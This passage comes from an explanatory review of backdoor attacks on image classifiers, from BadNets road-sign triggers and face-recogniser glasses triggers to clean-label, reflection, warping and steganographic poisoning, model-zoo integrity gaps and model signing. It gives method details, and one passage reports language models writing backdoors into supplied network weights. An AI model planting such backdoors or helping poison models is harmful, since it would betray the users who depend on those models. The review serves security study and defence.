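To look for the backdoor deeper in the network, the researchers took the detector trained to give random labels and averaged the outputs of its last convolutional layer, once over clean pictures and once over pictures with the trigger. The difference between the averages showed three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The rest of the layer hardly changed. If the backdoor depends on only a few neurons, a defender might disable it by pruning them, which is the idea behind one family of later defences, but the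 attacker can also use those neurons.

### From American signs to Swedish ones

In the last experiment the attacker uploads the American detector to a public collection, and a user downloads it to build a detector for Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and trains new fully connected layers from scratch, as many tutorials recommended at the time. The new detector has five classes instead of three, and every Swedish training picture is clean.

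The trigger neurons are in the layers that the user keeps, and the team confirmed that these neurons still fired when a Swedish sign carried the trigger. As in the worked example, the new layers have not learned to link this signal to any particular label, so the trigger can make the Swedish detector less accurate but cannot make it output a label the attacker chose.

Gu and colleagues also tried strengthening the backdoor before uploading the detector. They multiplied the trigger neurons' incoming weights and biases by up to 100. In the filter from the worked example, a factor of 20 would raise the output over the white square from 1 to 20. An ordinary grey patch would go from −4.4 to −88, which ReLU still turns into 0. The 2017 version of the paper mentions multiplying only the weights, but that would give the grey patch a value of 20 × 3.6 − 8 = 64, and the filter would fire on almost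 everything.

| Swedish detector | Clean signs read correctly (%) | Signs with trigger read correctly (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the honest detector | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| Built on the backdoored detector | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| Same, trigger neurons × 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| Same, × 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| Same, × 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| Same, × 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
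| Same, × 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

Without amplification, the backdoor clearly survived but was much weaker. The trigger lowered the backdoored Swedish detector's score by 13.3 points, against 2.5 for the clean detector. The effect also varied by class. On mandatory signs, the backdoored detector lost 22.3 points and the clean one only 4.8. On warning signs, the backdoored detector lost 22.6 points, but the clean one lost 17.3, so most of that fall probably has nothing to do with the backdoor.

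On clean signs, the backdoored detector was 2.2 points more accurate than the one without a backdoor, so a user comparing their accuracy on such signs would have chosen the backdoored detector.

Amplifying the trigger neurons' output made the trigger more damaging but reduced accuracy on clean signs, to 59.4% at a factor of 100. The neurons were evidently a little active on some clean Swedish signs, and amplification magnified that activity too. Had they been completely inactive on those signs, multiplying their output would have changed nothing.

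### What the 25% refers to

According to the abstract, the backdoor persists through retraining and causes an average drop in accuracy of 25%, but neither version of the paper states the baseline for that drop. The figure cannot come from the plain transfer experiment, where the difference was 13.3 points. The text reports a drop of more than 25% for the detector with its trigger neurons amplified 20 times, which correctly classified 45.1% of signs with the trigger. The baseline that fits best is the 70.2% accuracy of the Swedish detector without the backdoor on signs with the trigger, which gives a drop of 25.1 percentage points. Measured against its own accuracy on clean signs, the amplified detector lost 23.2 points.

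The same passage reports a 3% drop in clean accuracy, which is harder to derive from the accuracy figures. The amplified detector's 68.3% is 4.4 points below the detector without a backdoor and 6.6 points below the backdoored detector without amplification. The gap is 3.0 points only when the comparison is with the version amplified 10 times.

The 25% figure comes from comparing a network whose backdoor the attacker had deliberately strengthened with a separate, clean network. This evidence suggests that the effect would be smaller after retraining a model whose backdoor had not been strengthened.

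Press coverage mixed up the two sign experiments from the start. The Register's *Boffins bust AI with corrupted training data* reported that the transfer experiment made a stop sign read as a speed limit, but that result came from the American detector before any retraining.

### Missing checksums in the model zoo

The Swedish scenario depends on somebody downloading the wrong file, so Gu and colleagues looked at how easily that could happen. In 2017, the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki for users of the Caffe deep learning software, listed 39 models. A typical entry linked to a short GitHub page with a description, a link to the weights on another server and, ideally, a checksum.

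An attacker could edit the wiki so that an entry led to a backdoored model and gave a valid checksum for it. They could also break into the server that held the weights, or swap the file during an unencrypted download. A checksum would expose the swapped file only if there was one and users compared it with the file they had downloaded.

Besides the 22 entries without a checksum, the survey found a popular model, Network in Network, whose checksum didn't match its file. Its author had probably updated the weights and forgotten to change the code. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch.

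For the 2019 version, the team counted again and found that 20 of 27 entries had no checksum. Caffe had a script that downloaded models and checked them properly, but it failed on 22 of the 27. The team also examined Keras, another framework, which stored a checksum for each of its built-in models, but a bug stopped the download function from comparing them. When the researchers replaced a checksum with zeros, Keras still loaded the model. They reported the bug to the Keras developers.

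"BadNets" recommended that users get pretrained models from trusted sources, over channels that protect the file in transit, and that repositories require digital signatures. It also called for research into detecting backdoors, perhaps by inspecting the parts of a network that never become active during validation.

### Scans and signatures in 2025 and 2026

Model sharing has since grown. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared five model-sharing hubs. Hugging Face, which by then had over 2.1 million models, was the only one with documented scanning of uploads. PyTorch Hub, which fetches models from GitHub, had no scanning or integrity checks.

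These scans look mainly for malware, such as code that runs when somebody opens a model file. A BadNet contains no such code, only weights for an ordinary architecture, so a malware scan would not detect it. A "safe" label is therefore little evidence that a model has no backdoor of this kind.

The delivery routes that worried Gu and colleagues are real, though the known cases involve other kinds of harm. In May 2026, The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* described a fake repository that copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model almost word for word. It showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though that figure was probably inflated. The repository delivered data-stealing software, but the same trick could deliver a backdoored sign reader. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* mentions a break-in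 at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got into its production systems, but does not mention any altered weights.

A standard for signing models now exists too, about eight years after the BadNets paper recommended signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The publisher's software computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum, for every file in the model, then signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recompute the hashes, and a change to even one weight causes a mismatch. The signature also ties the files to a publisher, so an attacker who replaces the model cannot simply replace the signature, as they could a bare checksum.

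NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has integrated the standard.

Publishers have been slow to sign their work when signing is optional. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that publishers on Hugging Face signed only 0.1% of commits (saved changes to a model's files) in 2023, and that only 23.9% of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires signatures, the signed share was 97.1%. The figures predate the new standard and may have improved, but they suggest that Gu and colleagues were right to say repositories should require signatures.

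A signature also does nothing unless somebody checks it. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) reports that the software companies use to load models onto their servers usually fetches the model from an address whose contents can change, and that the file is "verified against nothing". Even when NVIDIA has signed a model, the signature still has to be checked by hand at this point. The extra time is a poor reason to skip verification, since computing the hashes during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time.

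Developers don't seem to check the provenance of models in their own code. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe, mostly for reasons other than backdoored weights. They found 3,757 of them in public code, and found no sign of provenance checks in any of the usage patterns they extracted. Developers who check models carefully are less likely to use a flagged one, so the result is somewhat skewed towards those who don't. It is still discouraging that so many people used models with a public warning on them.

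Even if every model were signed, a dishonest trainer could still plant a backdoor. A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, so it will still be valid if the publisher planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned samples. Liu and Tsai (2026) make this point in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* about language models that third parties compress to run on ordinary computers. Someone who adds a backdoor during compression can sign the result just as an honest publisher can.

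Their remedy is to repeat the compression from the signed original and compare the files bit by bit. None of the 198 popular repositories they examined contained enough detail for this, though they were still able to reproduce some files by working out the missing settings. Repeating the compression would also reproduce any backdoor already in the original.

For a downloaded sign detector, the comparable check would be to search its training pictures for stop signs labelled as speed limits. Users can seldom do this. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, and only 7.1% had metadata that listed their training datasets.

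## How can glasses make a face recogniser name the wrong person?

In most of the BadNets experiments, the attacker ran the training. In December 2017, Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker only needs to add pictures to a face recogniser's training set to plant a backdoor. The recogniser then identifies anyone wearing the right glasses as a person the attacker chose. In February 2018, *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, covered the case where the attacker has a finished network but none of its training pictures.

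Both attacks target closed-set identification, not the comparison of embeddings that working systems more often use.

### A list of 1,283 people

Chen and colleagues used the YouTube Faces dataset, excluding people with fewer than 100 images, which left about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They set some images aside for making poisoned samples, so the simulated attacker never saw the victim's training data. They also kept ten images of each person for testing. The test images must often come from the same videos as the training images, so the clean accuracies below are higher than they would be on new videos.

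Chen and colleagues attacked two networks. They trained DeepID, which has nine layers, from scratch to a clean accuracy of 97.83%. They retrained only the last layer of VGG-Face, a 38-layer network that its makers had already trained on 2.6 million pictures of celebrities, and reached 99.56%. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target label a probability above 0.85. Below that, the system would return "not sure". The results that follow are for DeepID unless VGG-Face is mentioned.

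### A single photograph as the trigger

In the simplest version, the trigger is one photograph of a face. The attacker makes a few copies, adds random noise to each and puts them in the training set under the target's name. The noise changes each colour value by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Five such copies were enough to make the network give the target label to the original photograph and all 20 new noisy copies in each of the ten repeats of the experiment. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

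The test that used only five pictures among 600,000 was easy. The slight noise left the pose, lighting and expression unchanged, so the network only had to memorise one picture. The team later got the same 100% with photographs from their own camera, but each photograph again served as its own trigger. Neither test shows that a new photograph of the same person would work, which is what an attacker standing at a door would need.

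### Blending a pattern into a face

For a trigger that works on anybody's face, Chen and colleagues mixed a second image into the photograph. With $x$ for the face, $k$ for the trigger image and $\alpha$ for a number between 0 and 1, each pixel becomes

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.2, a face pixel of 200 and a trigger pixel of 50 give 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170. The attacker can use a small $\alpha$ in the training pictures, where somebody might look at them, and a larger one during the attack. The team tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random coloured dots. With 115 poisoned samples, the attack success rates were as follows, in per cent:

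| Trigger image | $\alpha$ in training | Attack at $\alpha$ = 0.1 | Attack at $\alpha$ = 0.2 | Attack at $\alpha$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 37.3 | 83.0 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 24.2 | 75.4 | – |
| Random dots | 0.1 | 3.4 | 38.5 | 68.9 |
| Random dots | 0.2 | 1.8 | 53.7 | 97.4 |

At an $\alpha$ of 0.02, no colour value can change by more than about 5, so the cartoon is practically invisible in the training pictures, yet the network still learned it. The dots had to be stronger for the network to learn them, but they are still hard to see at 0.2, where the cartoon looks like a watermark.

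Clean accuracy stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned samples. It fell furthest, to 95.6%, with 1,154 samples at an $\alpha$ of 0.02. Those samples are almost ordinary faces labelled with the wrong name, which probably explains the drop.

Blending over the whole picture is little use in front of a camera, because the attacker would have to edit the image inside the system. Chen and colleagues therefore restricted the formula to an accessory:

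$$x'_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha k_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\,x_{ij} & \text{where the glasses cover the picture} \\ x_{ij} & \text{everywhere else} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, this pastes opaque glasses onto the face. A person can produce roughly the same picture by wearing the glasses.

### Sunglasses and black frames

The researchers took images of two pairs of glasses from the internet, purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses, and pasted them in several sizes onto photos of faces. With opaque, medium-sized glasses, 57 poisoned samples gave an attack success rate of about 90%. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5 and 98.0%.

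They also tested the backdoored networks on faces with a different pair of glasses. The networks gave none of these faces the target label, so they had not learned to give that name to everyone in glasses. *Fine-Pruning* later reproduced the sunglasses attack on DeepID with the same dataset. The backdoored network had 97.8% accuracy on clean images, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

The attack was less reliable when the glasses were faint in training ($\alpha$ of 0.2) and opaque only during the attack. The medium and large purple sunglasses still had a success rate above 90% with 57 samples. The large black frames reached only 7.25%, and the medium ones 22.13% even with 115 samples. Every pair tested passed 90% with 577 samples. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes. The paper's headline figure of about 50 samples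 therefore applies only to the more effective glasses, and other pairs can need ten times as many.

### What 57 pictures amount to

The poisoning rate was about 0.01% (57 out of 600,000). Such a low rate makes the attack look more extraordinary than it is, because of how the network was shown its training pictures.

Some people in the dataset have far more pictures than others, so the training program draws 90 pictures of each person in every epoch (round of training), or 115,470 in total. The researchers seem to have based their sample sizes on this total, since 57, 115 and 577 are about 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.5% of it.

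Poisoned pictures make up a much larger share of the target's own class. The average person has about 470 pictures, so if the attacker adds 57, 11% of the pictures under the target's name are poisoned. If the program draws 90 pictures from this combined set in each epoch, about 10 of them are poisoned. If it instead uses all 57 plus 90 real ones in every epoch, the share is 39%. The paper doesn't specify which method the program used. With 577 poisoned pictures, more than half the pictures under that name would show other people either way.

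The clean data also does nothing to weaken the link between the purple sunglasses and the target. Presumably nobody else in the dataset wears those exact sunglasses, so every training image that shows them has the target's label.

Overall clean accuracy can't show how the attack affects the target, because even if the network failed on all ten of the target's test pictures, accuracy over the 12,830 test pictures would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. A person who opened the target's folder would have a better chance of noticing the attack, because about one picture in ten would show a stranger, however faint the glasses were.

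### Five people in real glasses

Five friends of the researchers posed at five angles in each of two real pairs of glasses, red-framed reading glasses and black sunglasses. To test one person, the team trained the network on the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus up to 180 YouTube faces with the glasses blended in digitally. The network had therefore never seen the tested person's face.

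The results varied widely between people. With the sunglasses, two of the five people reached 100% with 40 poisoned samples, while the other three were still below 100% with 200. The reading glasses worked less well. With 80 samples, everyone reached at least 20%, but that can mean only one of a person's five photographs. Chen and colleagues stress that everyone had at least one angle that worked, even in some cases where little more than the side of the glasses was visible. This matters if an attacker can keep trying, but would matter less at a door that locks after a few failures.

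The experiment shows that the backdoor can respond to glasses on a real face, but 25 photographs per pair are too few to estimate how often it would do so. A later study tested seven kinds of real object on more people.

### Three defences that failed

Chen and colleagues first considered detecting the attack by counting the pictures under each name, since the attacker has to add some under the target's name. This fails because the counts were already very uneven before the attack.

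They then tried removing unusual pictures. They averaged all the training pictures pixel by pixel and discarded the 5% that differed most from the average, or about 30,000 pictures in a set of 600,000. None of the poisoned samples was among them, whether the trigger was a single photograph or faint glasses. This is not very surprising, because a different background or lighting changes the pixels much more than faint glasses do.

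The third defence was to start from a network that somebody had trained on clean pictures, which is why the team included VGG-Face. It helped against some triggers:

| Trigger | Poisoned samples | Attack success rate on VGG-Face (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single photograph | 5 | 100 |
| Random dots | 11 | 99.9 |
| Purple sunglasses, opaque in training | 230 | 93.1 |
| Purple sunglasses, faint in training | 1,154 | 95.1 |
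| Hello Kitty | 1,154 | 92.7 |

The faint sunglasses needed far more poisoned samples than on DeepID, but the random dots needed fewer. Real glasses were no harder to use than on DeepID. One volunteer's reading glasses worked in all five photographs with 20 poisoned samples, whereas 200 had not been enough on DeepID.

Here the early layers are clean and the last layer learns from poisoned samples, the reverse of the Swedish road-sign experiment. The last layer can learn to connect whatever the early layers already detect about the sunglasses to the target label.

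All three defences are weak tests of the attack because none of them checks whether the pictures under one name show the same person. Different people's faces under one name are the most obvious flaw in these poisoned samples.

### Starting from a finished network

In Liu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker downloads a recogniser, alters it and publishes the altered copy. They demonstrated this on VGG-Face with its original list of celebrities.

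The obvious method is to train the network a little further on public photographs of other people, with a trigger added and the target's name as the label. In tests, the trigger then worked on 99% of the new faces but only 36% of pictures of people the network was already trained to recognise. The network already linked those people's faces strongly to the right names, and the small changes from the extra training were too weak to override this.

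Their solution was to find a neuron that already responds strongly to something and design the trigger around it. The attacker first picks a shape and position for the trigger, such as a logo in one part of the picture, and then a neuron in a middle layer. Liu and colleagues chose the neuron with the largest total weight, ignoring signs, on its connections from the layer before. A program then adjusts the pixels inside the shape to push the neuron's output $f_n(x)$ towards a high value $v$:

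$$x \;\leftarrow\; x - \eta\, M \odot \nabla_x \big(v - f_n(x)\big)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each step, and $M$ is a grid with 1 inside the shape and 0 outside, so the rest of the picture doesn't change. This is the procedure that trains a network, except that it changes pixels instead of weights. In one test it raised the output of the chosen, well-connected neuron from 0 to 107, while the output of a neuron picked at random stayed at 0. The attack succeeded on 91.6% of pictures of known people when it used the well-connected neuron and 47.4% when it used the random one.

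The attacker also needs training pictures, or the retraining will damage the network's ability to recognise ordinary faces. Liu and colleagues made substitutes for photographs of everyone on the list. For each person, they started with an average of many public face photographs and adjusted all its pixels until the network was almost certain that it showed that person. A smoothing step kept neighbouring pixels similar, so that the network wouldn't learn from speckle. The results mostly don't look like those people, but the network responds to them as it would to real photographs, which is enough to preserve what it has learned.

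Finally, the attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron. Each substitute picture appears twice in the training data, once unchanged and labelled with its own person's name, and once with the trigger added and labelled with the target's name. This strengthens the path from the neuron to the target label and weakens other connections to that label, so that ordinary faces aren't mistaken for the target's. The equivalent in the white-square example would be to find a filter that already detects the trigger and then add the weight of 8.

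On a laptop, computing the trigger took 13 minutes and retraining took 218. Making the substitute pictures took 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. The paper's claim that the attack can alter a very complex model "within a single day" is therefore wrong for its face recogniser, but holds for the smaller networks tested.

### Known faces and strangers

The unaltered network identified 78.0% of the original test pictures correctly. The altered versions scored as follows, in per cent:

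| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Success on people in the list | Success on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 71.7 | 86.8 | 100 |
| Apple logo | 75.4 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Watermark across the picture | 74.8 | 59.1 | 100 |
| Covering 4% of the picture | 55.2 | 71.5 | 100 |
| Covering 7% of the picture | 72.0 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Covering 10% of the picture | 78.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 70% transparent | 71.8 | 36.2 | 91.0 |

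Small triggers reduced clean accuracy. The one that covered 4% of the picture lowered it by almost 23 points, which a user would surely notice. The 10% trigger didn't lower it at all, but a square of that area is nearly a third as wide as the picture. One passage in the paper describes the Apple logo as 70% transparent, which is hard to believe given the last row. It was probably nearer 30%.

The trigger worked better on outsiders because the network has no label for them. Without the trigger, the network matched them to arbitrary people on the list with very low confidence, so the trigger only had to override a weak match. An intruder would normally be an outsider, so the last column is more relevant to a break-in.

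Because the attacker computes the trigger from the network, it might work partly as an adversarial example. An experiment by Liu and colleagues on another face network, which estimates age, provides a control. They retrained the last two layers of the honest and backdoored versions to recognise gender. Adding the trigger then lowered accuracy from 76.7 to 74.8% for the honest version and from 76.2 to 56.0% for the backdoored one, so most of the effect came from the tampering, at least in this case.

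An attacker can also make the altered network look more accurate than the original. In the experiments, extra retraining on the public dataset used for testing raised accuracy on pictures without the trigger to 79.6%. The trigger then worked on 67.2% of pictures of people in the list and 98.3% of pictures of outsiders.

As a defence, Liu and colleagues suggest checking which wrong names a network gives. The unaltered network spread its mistakes almost evenly over the list of names, while the altered one gave the target's name noticeably more often than other wrong names. It is unclear from the paper whether this count included pictures with the trigger. If it did, a user who doesn't know the trigger could not repeat the test.

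### What each attacker needs

| | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can add pictures to the training set | Has the finished network and can get others to use an altered copy |
| Can do without | The network's design, its weights and the other training pictures | The original training pictures |
| Trigger | Glasses of the attacker's choice | A pattern computed from the network |
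| Work involved | Editing and labelling some pictures | Several days of computing for the face recogniser |
| Evidence left with the victim | Poisoned pictures | Changed weights |

Chen and colleagues' attack is more practical for someone who has to walk up to a camera, because the attacker can buy a pair of glasses first and build the backdoor around it. Liu and colleagues tried starting from an arbitrary trigger and strengthening the neurons that responded to it, but got only 64% success and 65% accuracy on clean images. An attacker using their computed pattern instead would have to print and wear it, and they tested it on faces only by adding it to image files.

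### Changing the weights directly

Liu and colleagues still used training to find the new weights, but an attacker who has the file can also edit the weights directly. Abbasi and colleagues note that direct editing may leave no clear trace in the training data, in which case a search for poisoned pictures would find nothing.

In *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, Dumford and Scheirer (2018) made a backdoor triggered by the impostor's own face, so the impostor doesn't have to wear anything special. They made random changes to 1% of the weights in a face network's first layer and kept those that made it accept a particular impostor as a particular user and lowered accuracy on everyone else by no more than 1.5 points. They made 300 to 400 attempts for each of 150 pairs of people. In 15% of the pairs, the network accepted the impostor at least 40% of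 the time.

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, used a calculation instead of a search. They transformed only the last grid of weights, using photographs of the people they wanted the network to confuse and no training. The altered network classified pictures of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time. Both studies attacked systems that compare embeddings.

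Hong, Carlini and Kurakin built a backdoor with an ordinary trigger, much as in the worked example, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They inserted filters that match the trigger, strengthened the path from those filters to the target label and set biases so that the path stayed inactive on clean pictures. For a network that recognises public figures, they also adjusted the trigger to suit the network. Clean accuracy and attack success were both 99%, compared with 98% and 97% respectively for a backdoor made by poisoning. The work took about an hour. After retraining on clean pictures, the handcrafted backdoor still worked 98% of the time, and the poisoned one 94%.

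Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that flipping a single bit of a stored network can be enough to plant a backdoor. Rowhammer disturbs part of a computer's memory so that nearby bits change, which lets the attacker alter a network after its owner has installed it.

Editing weights by hand used to take expertise, but language models can now do some of it. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five language models the weights of trained networks and a description of the backdoor they wanted. The models could not run the networks or see any of the task's pictures. On a network for CIFAR-10, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.75% of the weights and reached 100% attack success, while clean accuracy fell from 91.96% to 90.53%. Three of the other four also reached 100% but reduced clean accuracy more. The worst of these, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reduced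 it to 69.47%, low enough for any owner to notice. The study didn't include a face recogniser.

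## How are poisoned images hidden from human inspectors?

Someone inspecting the training sets described so far could spot a poisoned image by a pattern that doesn't belong in the picture or a label that doesn't match it. Chen and colleagues used a cartoon so faint that it was almost invisible, but the faces were still labelled with the wrong name.

Human inspectors can find wrongly labelled poisoned images without checking the whole dataset. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 dirty-label samples among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and inspected by eye the 300 images whose labels it rated least likely. About 20 of these were poisoned, and several had plainly wrong labels.

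### Poisoning with the right label

Clean-label poisoning avoids mislabelled images by altering only images that already belong to the target class, but simply adding the trigger to them barely works. When Turner and colleagues put a small corner pattern on 1,250 of the 5,000 images in the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes they could target.

The earlier worked example shows why. Training strengthens the weight from the trigger filter to the labelled class in proportion to $(1-p)\,h$, where $h$ is the filter's output and $p$ is the probability the model gives to that class. If the attacker relabels a stop sign as a speed limit, $p$ is 0.018 and $1-p$ is 0.98. If the attacker instead adds the white square to a genuine speed-limit sign that the model already recognises with 97.6% confidence, $1-p$ is only 0.024, so the weight increase is about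 40 times smaller.

The attacker therefore has to make the image harder to recognise without making it look wrong to a person. Turner and colleagues did this in two ways before adding the trigger. One used an image generator to shift the picture slightly towards another class. The other changed the pixels to raise a separate, already trained network's loss on the correct label, as in an adversarial example. They limited the total change so that, if spread evenly, it would alter each colour value by about 5 on the 0–255 scale.

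With the second method, 75 poisoned samples (0.15% of the training set) gave attack success rates above 50% for half the classes. Accuracy on clean images didn't visibly change, except when every training image in the target class was poisoned. The network then relied completely on the trigger and failed on ordinary images of that class.

Two further measurements support the explanation. When the team removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the network's loss on them stayed high throughout training, so the network had not learned to recognise them in any other way. Adding a little random noise to the images helped the attack, but adding a lot hurt it. If the noise leaves nothing recognisable in the picture, the network needs only a weak link to the trigger to predict the label, and that link won't override a clear picture later.

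The corner pattern was still visible, so the researchers reduced it to a change of 16 in each colour value. They also repeated it in all four corners, because random cropping and mirroring during training made a single corner useless. This version needed about 300 poisoned samples, whereas an ordinary dirty-label attack worked well with 75. After training, the attacker could still use the full-strength pattern, which raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint pattern's had exceeded 20%. The researchers judged that the altered images matched their labels, but did not ask outside viewers.

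In a variant called the hidden-trigger attack, the trigger is absent from the training set and appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the attacker slightly alters images of the target class so that the network's internal features for them resemble those for images with the trigger. However, the attacker has to know the structure of the victim's model.

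Clean-label attacks generally succeed less often than dirty-label ones, even with more poisoned samples, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). There are exceptions. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack from 2023 that needs only limited knowledge of the target class and works at very low poisoning rates, and a newer one, FFCBA, that plants backdoors for several target labels at once.

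### Stripes and reflections

The attacker can spread a faint pattern over the whole picture instead of adding a small patch. A 2019 method known as SIG adds a sine wave, $\Delta\sin(2\pi f j/m)$, to every pixel in column $j$ of a picture $m$ pixels wide. This produces $f$ soft vertical stripes, which are faint when $\Delta$ is small.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, wanted a pattern that a viewer would have an innocent explanation for. Their attack, Refool, imitates a photograph taken through glass:

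$$x' = x + x_R \otimes k$$

Here $x_R$ is an unrelated photograph, and $k$ dims, blurs or doubles it, as a pane of glass would. The researchers started with 5,000 ordinary photographs and repeatedly trained test networks to find the 200 that worked best as reflections. They selected these photographs once, using German road signs, and reused them against every other dataset.

Refool and SIG are both clean-label attacks. The researchers compared them with Turner's method, poisoning 20% of the target class each time:

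| Pictures | Poisoning rate (%) | Clean accuracy, honest network (%) | Clean accuracy with Refool (%) | Success, Turner's method (%) | Success, SIG (%) | Success, Refool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs (GTSRB) | 3.16 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 78.0 | 73.3 | 91.7 |
| Belgian signs | 2.31 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 46.3 | 51.9 | 85.7 |
| Chinese signs | 0.91 | 97.1 | 95.0 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 91.7 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 0.57 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 81.3 |

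The German result is less general than it looks. If 20% of the target class is 3.16% of the training set, that class must contain about 16% of all the pictures, whereas it would contain just over 2% if all 43 classes were the same size. The team also removed every sign picture less than 100 pixels high or wide, so the reflections appeared only in large, clear pictures.

A network trained on many different reflections might also respond to ordinary ones, such as those in a windscreen. The clean test pictures had no added reflections, so the accuracy figures don't rule this out.

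### Bending the picture

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) warp the image instead of adding a patch, stripe or reflection. They lay a coarse grid of 4×4 points over the image, shift each point in a random direction and smooth the shifts out over all the pixels. This warp is the trigger, and it is the same for every image. The shifts average less than a pixel, or under about 2 cm on a 60 cm sign.

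At first the networks learned to detect small traces that resampling leaves in the pixels rather than the warp itself, which made the backdoor easy for a scanning program to find. Nguyen and Tran therefore gave 10% of the training images the chosen warp and the target label. They gave another 20% a different random warp but kept their correct labels, so resampling alone no longer predicted the target label.

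On GTSRB, clean accuracy was 99.0% and the attack success rate was 98.8%. The network still classified 98.0% of signs with other warps correctly. On CelebA, with the usual eight attribute classes, clean accuracy was 79.0%, the attack success rate was 99.3%, and accuracy on images with other warps was 76.7%.

In WaNet, the attacker trains the model, so the victim never sees the poisoned training images. The warp only has to escape notice when the attacker uses the backdoor. Anyone who did check the training set could spot the poisoned images more easily by their wrong labels than by the warp.

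### Forty people look at road signs

Nguyen and Tran also ran the most useful test with human viewers. For each of five attacks, they explained to 40 people how the attack worked, then showed them 25 GTSRB pictures mixed with altered copies of them and asked which were genuine.

| Trigger | Altered pictures taken for genuine (%) | Genuine pictures taken for altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7 | 6.1 |
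| Blended image | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Reflection (Refool) | 2.3 | 13.1 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 38.6 | 17.4 |

People who knew what to look for caught nearly all the stripes and reflections. They even missed reflections less often than they missed an ordinary patch. An inspector who hadn't been warned might well accept a reflection as natural, but this test didn't measure how often that would happen.

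Viewers caught 61% of the warped pictures, so the paper's claim that the warp is imperceptible is too strong. The giveaways included a round sign that wasn't quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

Warped pictures would be much harder to find in a real dataset than in the test, where half the pictures were altered. If 100 pictures in a set of 10,000 were warped, inspectors as accurate as the viewers in the test would flag about 61 of them, along with some 1,720 genuine ones. Only about 3% of the flagged pictures would be poisoned.

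To see whether the warp survives being photographed, Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped pictures on a screen and took photos of them with a phone. The attack still worked on 96% of the warped ones. However, the software had warped those pictures before they reached the screen. To do the same in the street, the attacker would have to bend the sign or replace it with a distorted copy.

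### A different trigger for every picture

When every poisoned image has the same trigger, anyone who finds one such image knows what to look for in the rest. Several groups therefore made the trigger depend on the image, often using steganography, which hides a message inside a picture.

The simplest form of steganography hides data in the last bits of each colour value. A computer stores a value from 0 to 255 as eight bits, and changing the last three alters it by at most 7. In *Securing AI Models Against Backdoor Attacks*, Ahmadi, Chen and Lin (2024) used those three bits of GTSRB pictures to hide an image of a stop sign, with "stop" as the target label. They poisoned under 2% of the training set. On their deepest network, the attack succeeded 88 to 98% of the time, depending on the size of the hidden image, while clean accuracy fell from 98.2% to between 95.2 and 96.5%. The attack was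 less reliable on a shallow network, where it succeeded 61 to 93% of the time.

The paper describes the trigger as virtually imperceptible but reports no test of whether people notice it. It also does not report how often a network without the backdoor classifies the same altered pictures as stop signs, which would be a useful control because the trigger is a stop sign.

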